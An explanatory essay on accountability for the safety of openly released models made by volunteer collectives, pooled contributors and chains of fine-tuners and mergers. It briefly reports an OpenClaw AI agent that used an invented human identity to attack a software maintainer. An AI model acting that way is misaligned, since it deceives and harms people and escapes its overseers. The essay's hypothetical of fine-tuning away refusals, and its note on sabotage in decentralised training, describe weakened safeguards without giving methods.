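# Who Is Accountable for the Safety of AI Models Built by Volunteers and Chains of Developers

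## What does accountability mean when a model has many makers?

Most well-known AI models have an obvious maker. Anthropic makes Claude and OpenAI makes the GPT models, so a person harmed by one of them at least knows which company to complain to. Many other models have no single maker. A research collective may build one with volunteers, strangers may lend their computers or data to train another, and thousands of people alter models that others have released and publish the results. Being accountable for such a model means being identifiable as the party that must explain, correct or answer for its safety. The subject draws on machine learning, the law of regulation and compensation, and an older argument in political philosophy about what happens to blame when many people contribute to one result.

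### How a model comes to have many makers

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it continues a piece of text. Training sets these numbers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes how a trainer picks an architecture (the layout of the calculations), assembles a dataset, and runs an algorithm that encodes features of the data in the weights. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication. Training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months on 384 processors, and the computing for its development and training cost an estimated 2 to 5 million dollars.

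Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on more specialised data. It changes the model's behaviour, and anybody who has the weights and some computing power can do it. LMSYS, a research group, fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had contributed. It released the result as Vicuna, which other people could then fine-tune. For this reason Lee and colleagues insist that a model is "base" or "fine-tuned" only in relation to other models. The words describe how somebody made a model, not a technical feature of it. A rule that holds "the maker of the base model" accountable therefore applies to a different person depending on which model one starts from. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations' positions are also relative, and one actor can be both "upstream" (nearer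 the origin) and "downstream" (nearer the end user).

Merging needs even less work. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines it as combining separately trained networks directly in their weights, without additional training data and with little or no optimisation. In the simplest case, the merge author averages two files number by number. Suppose that two people have each fine-tuned the same base, with weights $\theta_0$, and have ended up with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The average is

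$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

Each bracket is what Crisostomi calls a task vector, the change one fine-tuner made to the base. The merged model is the base plus half of each change.

Strangers can do all of this only because of open release. The trainer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download, run and alter them. This leaves the trainer with far less control than running the model on its own servers and selling access. Weights can also be released against the maker's wishes. Meta at first gave out Llama's weights only on request, but someone soon leaked them on the website 4chan.

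Hugging Face hosts almost two million models, but 1% of them account for 99% of the downloads, according to Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. Ritch (2026) reports in *Spanner* that most open language models descend from other language models and that their documentation is frequently incomplete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, many of them by independent developers.

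### Collectives, pools and chains

Many makers can stand in quite different relations to one another, and the relation affects who can answer for the model.

In a volunteer collective, the members set out to build a model or dataset together. BigScience, which made BLOOM, had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries. EleutherAI is another well-known example. The members talk to each other and have some way of reaching decisions, even if the group has no legal form and so cannot itself be sued.

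In a pool, people supply something needed to train a model. Some lend their computers over the internet, which is called decentralised training. Others give data, as ShareGPT's users did. Contributors need not see the finished model or have any say in it, but somebody has to organise the training run, and that organiser is an obvious person to question.

A derivation chain has no organiser. Each maker builds on what the previous one published, and the makers may never communicate. The chain can also begin with a model from a collective or a pool, in which case it has the difficulties of both.

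Large businesses already build on other people's open weights. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the firms' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing. They therefore have no supplier's contract to rely on if a model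 fails.

The committees worry mainly about dependence on China, and these chains are short and start with a famous company. But their foreword describes the general pattern, in which a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, none of which has to disclose where the model came from.

### Accountability, responsibility, duty and liability

Everyday speech uses "responsible" for at least four different things, and arguments about open models often slide from one to another.

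The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" (quoted in Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026, *No One to Blame*). The actor has to explain and justify what it did, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. A forum may be a court or a regulator, but also a journalist or the people who were harmed. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use this definition to identify four things that any accountability scheme has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

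Moral responsibility concerns a person's own part in an outcome. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) sets out the usual test, under which people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

A regulatory duty is an obligation that public law places on a class of actors, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm.

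Moral responsibility, accountability and legal liability often occur separately. A volunteer who carelessly lets dangerous material into a dataset may bear some moral responsibility for what follows without owing a regulator anything. A maintainer who publishes an honest account of a fault, and a fix, has behaved accountably even if no court would order payment. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may also designate someone as accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because that party has the money to pay or is the only one able to explain it. Thompson argues that accountability should stay close to responsibility, because sanctions are less likely to change anyone's conduct if they fall on people who could not reasonably have seen themselves as responsible.

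### The safety duties over a model's life

"The safety of the model" is also too vague to hold anyone accountable for, so it helps to break it into tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) found four stages of governance in the regulatory systems it compared: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then correct the failure and improve the safeguards. That sequence suits a firm that oversees its technology from start to finish, but a more detailed list works better for a model that passes between strangers.

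| Safety duty | What it involves | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Choosing the training data and filtering out harmful material | Whoever assembles the dataset, and each later fine-tuner |
| Testing | Measuring how the model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests | Each maker for their own version; the deployer for the actual use |
| Documentation | Recording the base models, data, test results and known limits | Each maker, for the benefit of the next |
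| Release decision | Deciding whether to publish the weights, and on what terms | Whoever holds the weights |
| Monitoring | Watching for failures and misuse after release | Chiefly the deployer, who can see the use |
| Correction | Repairing a fault, warning users, withdrawing a version | The maker for future downloads; the deployer for the running product |
| Compensation | Paying a person whom the model has harmed | Anyone with money or insurance |

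The deployer is the party that uses a model in a product or service. The last column of the table shows what each party can do, which may differ from what it is obliged to do, and some parties can do more than others. A collective that finds a fault in its model can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded or the derivatives they have made.

Knowledge is also split. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. Deployers, who often have less technical skill, adapt models to the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about failures identified further up the chain. A vague statement of purpose adds to the problem. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a company releases a general-purpose model without specifying what it is for, and somebody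 applies it to a narrow task, part of the blame for a bad result may return to the company. With few records to settle such questions, each party can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

### The problem of many hands

Philosophers first discussed this difficulty in relation to government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

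The usual replies were to blame either whoever sat at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation collectively. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each individual had helped to cause the outcome and had done so willingly, and then examining their excuses.

In his later article, Thompson argued that holding individuals responsible is easier than it looks if the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Even so, the harm can exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for. To address this, Thompson proposed appointing named overseers to monitor the organisation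 and change it where necessary, so that someone can be blamed for the next failure.

A volunteer collective could readily follow this advice, but a derivation chain could not, because it contains no body with the power to appoint anyone. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem of many hands more strictly, limiting it to cases where a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members can. This definition is also hard to apply to a derivation chain, because people who have merely downloaded each other's files do not obviously form a collective.

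Machine learning adds its own complications. Cooper and colleagues describe a "recursive turn", in which a system's ready-made components are themselves the work of many hands. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the many hands in a trained model as "folded into a single artifact". In the averaging formula above, for example, every number in the merged file can carry something from all three sources. But anyone who still has the base and both fine-tunes can recover each person's change by subtraction. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing of this general kind as a technical challenge that researchers can address.

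Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that in some arrangements no available actor can explain, accept judgement and bear consequences, and that no effort within the arrangement will produce one who can. Their test case is OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity had attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and the agent's operator could not be identified. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions of unaccountability on their list. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Nguyen and colleagues accept that a different arrangement could make accountability possible. But they deny that better records and audits will always be enough, since even a perfect record of a crucial step does not identify the person behind it if that person is anonymous.

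### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer collective trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The model refuses certain dangerous requests, and the collective releases its weights openly.

Two hobbyists separately download the model, and each fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens, one fifteen-thousandth of the text the collective used. Each fine-tune removes the model's refusals, and both hobbyists publish their versions. An anonymous merge author then combines the two and uploads the result, which a small company builds into an app that gives health advice. A user of the app is injured and suffers a loss of 1,000,000 euros.

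Everyone in the chain has a defence. The collective released a model that did refuse. Either hobbyist can point out that the other's version had also lost its refusals, so the merged model might have lacked them anyway. The merge author trained nothing and only combined files that were already public. The company did not make the model and may never have heard of the hobbyists. The injured user has only the name on the app to start with.

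## How have volunteer research collectives divided responsibility?

Volunteer collectives can appoint overseers, as Thompson advised. Four such projects have divided responsibility differently: BigScience, EleutherAI, BigCode (which builds models that write computer code) and Marin (which publishes its work in progress). They differ in who could make decisions, who did the safety work, who could have stopped a release, and who remained to answer for the model afterwards.

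### How the projects began

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues recall in *BigScience* (2022) that companies then built most large language models privately, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm. A grant of time on Jean Zay let outsiders build one. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the founding members were Hugging Face and French researchers in language processing, who soon opened the project to the rest of the world.

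EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of software engineers and hobbyists, few of them from academic machine learning, who wanted to make a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that the founders wanted others to be able to use and study such a model, and did not want its dangers hidden from the public.

BigScience inspired BigCode, a similar project for computer code. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, proposed it to Wolf of Hugging Face, and the two companies signed a research agreement (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, 2023). Marin began at Stanford University in 2024. A non-profit called Open Athena now does most of the development, with contributions from a wider community, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026).

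| Project | Main results | Membership | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | BLOOM, and ROOTS, its 1.6-terabyte training dataset | More than 1,200 people registered | Ended in 2022 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B; the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset | Anyone who joins its chat server | A non-profit with paid staff since 2023 |
| BigCode | SantaCoder and StarCoder; The Stack, a dataset of source code | 675 participants in May 2023 | Released StarCoder 2 in 2024 |
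| Marin | Models with 8 and 32 billion parameters | Anyone who wants to contribute | Active, mainly through Open Athena |

### Who could decide

BigScience was formally run by consensus. It began with 10 working groups and ended with 30, on subjects from model architecture to law. Before settling a question, a group was supposed to address every concern raised by members who had relevant expertise or would be directly affected by the decision. The groups' chairs held a joint call every two weeks and had to warn other groups about decisions that concerned them.

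Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects, report that in practice Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held final authority in BigScience. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full-time, and only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. When the volunteers could not reach a decision before a deadline, the company often supplied people to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without this help. Both papers have co-authors at Hugging Face, which may have influenced their view of how much the company mattered. But a developer at EleutherAI, outside the company, gave Linåker and colleagues a similar account, saying that running a research project by committee took a great deal of time and produced compromise more than agreement.

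EleutherAI began as a server on the chat platform Discord, with almost no structure. Anyone who took part could call themselves a member. According to Phang and colleagues, a typical project started when somebody became curious about a question, often because of a new paper, and ran a few experiments alone. If the results attracted interest, that person recruited volunteers. Once the plan was clear enough, the group could ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing time, which came from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave and Google's TPU Research Cloud.

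Small projects can still start this way, but a core team now controls the group's two main software tools, one for training models and one for testing them. Thousands of people rely on the testing tool, and a careless change could break their work. A developer told Linåker and colleagues that the team values suggestions but that "we are the decision makers". If a volunteer suggests a project and no employee has time to lead it, the team sometimes asks the volunteer to lead it.

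BigCode wrote down its chain of command. A disagreement went first to the members of a working group, then to the group's leader, and finally to a steering committee led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, which could break a tie. Members needed a professional research background and had to accept a code of conduct. A BigScience participant told Linåker and colleagues that BigCode had learned from its predecessor's mistakes by giving more direction from the start and setting up fewer experimental groups.

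Marin borrows its methods from open-source software. It records every experiment publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where contributors propose changes that other people review. Even with open contribution, only a few people may be in charge. During the training of the 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

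Authority in these projects has tended to rest with the people who control the computers. Members can debate how to train a model, but someone with access to the machines has to start the training run and can stop it. The number of people worth questioning after a failure is therefore much smaller than the membership. Many ordinary contributors are also hard to trace. Akiki and colleagues could link only 365 of BigScience's more than 1,200 registered participants to anything the project released.

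### Who did the safety work

BigScience spread this work across many groups. Its members began with an ethical charter, a statement of shared values such as openness, inclusion and responsibility, which bound them morally but not legally. Few people joined in until there was a first draft to discuss. The organisers eventually put the final version to the members in a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for ethical debates.

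Other groups handled the data. Ideally, they would have agreed on rules for governing the data, chosen sources, prepared and analysed the text, and then used the analysis to improve the rules. But the supercomputer's schedule fixed the date by which the training text had to be ready, so the groups did much of the work in parallel. Akiki and colleagues admit that this worked better in some areas than others. The pressure here came from a public grant, but a company under commercial pressure might make the same compromise.

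BigScience invited all its members to propose tasks for testing the model and held an event to put the tasks into a common format. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) divides the tests into three kinds, which cover the model's internal workings, its performance in likely uses, and its bias and social impact. The last kind caused the most trouble, since existing methods mostly assumed English text or a particular type of model. The paper also warns that a bias test can expose a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one. Another group wrote the model card, a document that sets out how a model works, what it is for and how people should not use it.

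Most safety duties had a working group, but the members mostly had other jobs. BigScience could not pay its contributors, and Akiki and colleagues say that every effort depended on each person's motivation and free time. EleutherAI had the same problem. Phang and colleagues describe members who joined a project enthusiastically, then gradually did less, delivered late or never delivered. An unfinished safety test is easier to miss than unfinished training code, because the model cannot train without the code but works just as well without the test.

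The groups also meant different things by safety. BigScience concentrated on bias, representation, the rights of people in the data, and harmful uses. EleutherAI had been interested since its founding in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and in the possibility of a catastrophe. Phang and colleagues maintain that BigScience and LAION, a volunteer group that builds image datasets, gave those subjects little or no attention. This is one group's judgment of its peers, but it shows why a collective's promise to "do the safety work" isn't enough, since two conscientious groups could both make it and run almost entirely different tests.

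EleutherAI held nearly all its discussions in public as another safeguard, so that a passing expert could spot a mistake. Phang and colleagues cite the open-source maxim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. The maxim suits code better than models, because nobody can find a dangerous behaviour by reading billions of weights.

BigCode had money to spend on protecting privacy. The team worried that a model trained on public code might repeat passwords or email addresses that programmers had left in the code. Hugging Face spent $39,000 to have 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries mark the private information in 12,000 code samples. The team used their labels to train a detection model, which scored 90% on a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. It then used this model to mask names, addresses, keys and passwords before training StarCoder. The two companies behind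 BigCode also contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees to the whole project, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time.

When Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers about collaboration, motives and governance, they found safety largely absent from the answers and called this striking. Because the questions were not about safety, this is weak evidence that developers neglect it, but it does suggest that few of them think of safety as one of the jobs a project has to share out.

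### Who could stop a release

BigScience planned from the start to publish a model, and its recorded debates were about the terms of release. Members first considered banning commercial use, but "commercial" was hard to define and often a poor guide to whether a use would cause harm, so they wrote a licence that forbids particular harmful uses instead. Under the consensus rule, any member with relevant expertise could have objected if the tests had revealed something alarming. But the person with authority to hold the model back was an officer of Hugging Face, whom the volunteers had not appointed.

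EleutherAI is the only group known to have withheld work. Connor Leahy, a co-founder and its former head, has denied that EleutherAI ever believed in releasing everything. He says it published specific models for specific reasons, would not release anything that advanced the most capable systems, and delayed or withheld several discoveries because it thought the information was dangerous. Outsiders cannot verify this, because publishing a list of the withheld discoveries would defeat the purpose of withholding them.

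A group that works in public is limited in what it can keep secret. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI thought seriously about each major release but could not examine every conversation on its server, where it relied on members' good sense. Leahy, who later co-founded the AI alignment company Conjecture, concedes that the company protects information in ways that a volunteer community could not.

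Marin goes further and shares its code, data sources, discussions and failed experiments along with the weights, by its own account "in real-time". Withholding the finished weights would therefore achieve less than it would for a company, because another group with enough computing power could follow the published instructions to train a similar model. Anyone at Marin who wanted to prevent a dangerous model from spreading would have to object before the experiment began.

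BigCode said that if it could no longer maintain The Stack, it planned to stop distributing the dataset in its existing form and to narrow the permitted uses. Such a commitment is useful for a volunteer project because its members may lose interest long before people stop downloading what they made.

### Who answered afterwards

The organised part of BigScience ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022, before the public release of BLOOM in early July. Some working groups carried on for a time, and BigScience intended somebody to keep updating the model card. As the collaboration wound down, Jernite and colleagues strongly encouraged other people to form new groups and continue the work, but they did not, and perhaps could not, assign it to anyone.

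This was partly a choice. The organisers had several times discussed setting up a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff, but decided it would take too long. An informal project was also easier for many researchers to join, particularly those in industry, who might otherwise have needed formal approval from their managers. But some companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to join, and the project had no money for anything except computing. Akiki and colleagues present this as a question of convenience for the participants. It also matters to anyone the model might harm, because a project that never legally existed cannot receive a complaint or pay compensation. Hugging Face still hosts the files and is the obvious organisation to ask, but that doesn't settle whether EU law would regard it as BLOOM's provider.

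If the collective in the running example had followed BigScience's plan, the injured user might find a charter, a model card and a long list of authors, but no organisation to write to.

In March 2023 the volunteer collective EleutherAI announced a non-profit institute with full-time staff. Its funders included Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The institute maintains the group's software and continues to do research, including an experiment on filtering dangerous material out of training data. It gives regulators, users and journalists somebody to question, though it does not make every volunteer on the group's server accountable.

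BigCode's procedures were the most detailed. Its tool "Am I in The Stack" let programmers check whether the dataset contained their code and ask for its removal. BigCode also provided an email address for reporting malicious code or private data, and planned a cleaned version of the dataset every three months. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that the governance card was meant to inform the public about such choices and serve as an example for future projects.

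The opt-out tool had limited effect. By the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. That may mean few objected, and nobody BigCode interviewed about the tool wanted to remove their code. But some people who opted out would have preferred BigCode to ask permission first. Open licences also let people copy code from one repository (a project's online folder) to another, so removing the original might leave duplicates in the dataset. And by early May 2023 users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. BigCode made them agree to replace old copies with the latest usable version, but had no obvious way to check that they did.

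### A test of correction: the LAION-5B dataset

LAION, a German non-profit that depends on volunteers and donations, had to correct a much more serious fault. In March 2022 it released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to captioned images. Software had collected the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there were too many images for any team of volunteers to look through. Developers used parts of the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

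In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel chose which links to check using LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then used hashes, short codes computed from an image's contents, to compare the images with databases of known abuse material without having to look at them. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008.

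LAION immediately took the dataset and an earlier, smaller one offline. The repair took eight months. Volunteers could not search for the remaining images themselves, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. LAION needed help from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keep lists of known material and supplied hashes for comparison. On 30 August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. These included the 1,008 confirmed ones, and LAION thought many of the others no longer worked.

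The correction was partly successful. The fault went undiscovered for 21 months, until someone outside LAION found it. LAION could then act quickly because it still existed and controlled the official download. But it had no power over copies that other people had already made, and could only urge them to compare their lists with the new one and delete any entries missing from it.

The models were even harder to fix. Thiel recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version trained on part of LAION-5B, unless someone had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other copies and many derivatives stayed online. A dataset's maintainer can delete individual entries, but a model's weights don't store training data as separate entries, and Hughes and colleagues described removing specific information from a trained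 model as an unsolved technical problem.

Data selection deserves more of a collective's effort than its place at the start of the process might suggest, because it may be the collective's last chance to keep harmful material out of everything people later build.

### How long people keep looking after a model

LAION had an organisation behind it, but most models on Hugging Face have only an individual or a small team. In open-source software, long-term communities find and repair many of the faults. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) investigated whether communities form around open models and do the same. They collected the public records of 1,122,334 models from 247,838 accounts, covering May 2022 to December 2024, and counted every comment and proposed change.

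Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had any discussion. Activity on a model lasted 43.49 days on average and involved about two people. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, discussion peaked early and settled at a low level about 50 days after the first comment.

Larger communities tended to decline more sharply than smaller ones, whereas popular software projects usually last longer. Communities with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3 on Kendall's tau, which measured each community's trend on a scale from 1 for steady growth to −1 for steady decline.

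Users had moved on to newer models rather than lost interest in open ones, since the total number of comments on the platform rose steeply over the same period. Choksi and colleagues call these communities nomadic and argue that nobody stays long enough to develop rules or become a maintainer. A maintainer would have little to do anyway, because most outsiders can improve a model's documentation but not its weights, and developers with limited budgets usually prefer training a better model to repairing an old one. Linåker and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people mostly change published models to improve performance and seldom to fix faults.

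These figures probably exaggerate the neglect. The study counted only activity on Hugging Face, but EleutherAI's members talk on Discord and use Hugging Face mainly to store weights. A model may also have no comments because nobody has noticed a fault or because nobody uses it. One exception to the neglect was the maintainer of Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, who replied to each of the requests for data and code that the study examined and accepted substantial technical contributions from outsiders.

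Another of their cases, OrangeMix, looks much more like the merged model in the running example. It is an anime image generator descended from Stable Diffusion, and an individual using the name WarriorMama777 created it by merging other models. The model's page makes users responsible for any explicit images they generate. WarriorMama777 also admits to knowing that many of the merged models use material from a leaked model, whose training data some people might regard as illegal, and advises that this "should be watched carefully" without saying who should watch it.

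### What makes developers feel accountable

If nobody can compel a volunteer to fix a fault, much depends on whether the volunteer feels obliged to fix it. In *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*, Bartsch, Lother and colleagues interviewed 26 contributors to popular open-source AI software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which programmers use to build models. Sixteen contributed only in their free time, five contributed as full-time employees, and the other five also maintained a project.

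The developers had little reason to worry about legal liability. Of the 70 most popular projects that the researchers checked, 56 used one of two standard licences that provide the code "as is" and disclaim liability. Many developers had paid no attention to the licence anyway. They agreed that whoever uses the code should answer for the consequences.

Other things did make developers feel accountable. They took more care when they knew that many projects depended on their code, or when their names were attached to it and a future employer might read it. One worried that a single mistake could waste hundreds of hours of other people's time. Payment mattered too. Volunteers tended to think that people who had paid nothing had no right to make demands. One said, "You can't find something free and then ask for accountability". Employees tested their code more thoroughly at work than in their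 own projects.

Developers in the interviews also believed that feeling accountable improved their code but made them less willing to contribute. One maintainer predicted that nobody would do open-source work if they had to answer for everything they published. Bartsch and colleagues did not measure code quality or count how many people left, so their study shows only what developers expect. People who give their work away also have an interest in predicting that stricter rules would drive them off. In addition, these developers were writing software, whose faults are easier to trace to one person than those of a model.

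Even so, the findings help explain why some parts of a derivation chain get less care than others. The anonymous merge author in the running example is unpaid, has no reputation to protect, and may not know that a company has put the model into a health app. The findings also suggest that a collective should pay people to do the duties that must not lapse, such as testing before release and answering reports of harm afterwards. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, reached a similar conclusion about community management, telling Linåker and colleagues that it had decided to hire a manager because the volunteers who used to do the work kept moving on.

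## Who is in charge when contributors supply the computers or the data?

Decentralised training spreads the computers among many independent owners, but in the largest runs so far, a company made nearly all the decisions that affect safety. In the volunteer collectives, by contrast, authority went with the computers. Some supporters promise that decentralised training will spread authority too. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces the startup's Psyche training network, looks forward to models "that aren't controlled by any single entity".

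### How strangers train one model

Engineers normally train a large model on thousands of processors that constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Home internet is too slow for this. At typical upload speeds, and without special techniques, a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take 5,000 years to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In 2023, researchers showed that computers could communicate much less often. With their method, DiLoCo, each computer could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

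Most decentralised runs now repeat the same cycle:

1. Every participant downloads a full copy of the current model.
2. Each trains its copy on a different share of the text for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each works out how its weights have changed and uploads the changes in compressed form.
4. A checking program scores the uploads and rejects bad ones.
5. Every participant averages the accepted changes and adds the average to the model they all started from. They now hold identical copies again and return to the second step.

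Suppose that $R$ participants start a round with weights $\theta$, and that participant $r$ finishes with $\theta_r$. Leaving out the compression, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta_r - \theta)$$

With two participants, this formula is the same as the one for merging two fine-tunes, except that a decentralised run averages after every round instead of once. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect organised in 2024, went through roughly 900 rounds in 42 days. Each computer worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent several minutes exchanging results, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

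Participants can join or leave during training. INTELLECT-1 began with four nodes, each a server with eight high-end processors, and grew to 14. When a new node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Software handled routine departures by removing any node that sent no signal for six seconds. But when 4 of the 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team decided to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

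### How a network checks the work

Only approved contributors could join the INTELLECT-1 training run. If a run is open to anyone, somebody may submit junk, either to sabotage the model or to collect a reward without doing the work.

A program called Gauntlet chose which participants' changes to use in training Covenant-72B, a model from the company Covenant AI (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Gauntlet measures how well the model predicts a sample of text before and after applying a participant's changes, and compares the effect on the text assigned to that participant with the effect on other text. If the changes help more with the other text, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Gauntlet then selects up to 20 contributions for each round and scales them so that no single one dominates the average.

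Contributors to INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's next model, ran the model on maths and coding problems and sent its answers to a central cluster. The cluster, not the contributors, used those answers to update the model's weights. Each answer came with a short code computed from the model's internal calculations, which a trusted machine could check to confirm that the contributor had used the right model. The network penalised and expelled contributors whose submissions failed the checks, according to Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*.

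Nous Research calls practical verification for Psyche "still an open problem". It plans to have participants repeat some of each other's work and compare the results, but computers produce slightly different answers even when no one cheats, so the comparison has to allow some variation. If it allows too much, attackers could influence the model a little at a time.

All these checks are meant to protect the organiser by establishing that contributors did the work they were given. They don't establish that the work was safe, and nobody in the network checks the organiser. If the organiser's dataset contains instructions for making a weapon, a contributor who trains on it faithfully will pass.

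### Distributed and decentralised training

The word "decentralised" can hide this difference in power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separating distributed from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates computers in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community provides the computers and no central entity coordinates them. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) similarly distinguishes organisational training, as with Meta's Llama 3, from community-driven training, as with INTELLECT-1.

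Kryś and colleagues also use INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralised training, but it fits only half of their definition. Independent contributors provided the computers, but Prime Intellect coordinated them. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Their definition describes an aim several startups share. Most of what people call decentralised training, including the runs below, is a mixture of the two types.

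| Run | Size | Training | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 30 approved contributors, with up to 14 nodes at once |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | 285,000 maths and coding problems, starting from the existing model QwQ-32B | More than 800 nodes, open to anyone |
| Consilience, on Psyche (2025) | 40 billion | 20 trillion tokens planned; 1.2 trillion in the first run | Approved contributors |
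| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70, about 17 per round, open to anyone with the equipment |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens, then stopped | 48 processors in five American data centres |

These projects are small by commercial standards. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model.

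Covenant was also less open than "open to anyone" suggests. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz, who works on a competing system, concludes in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody could join, and the price alone does rule out most hobbyists. Covenant also rewarded its participants, so they were closer to contractors than to the unpaid members of BigScience.

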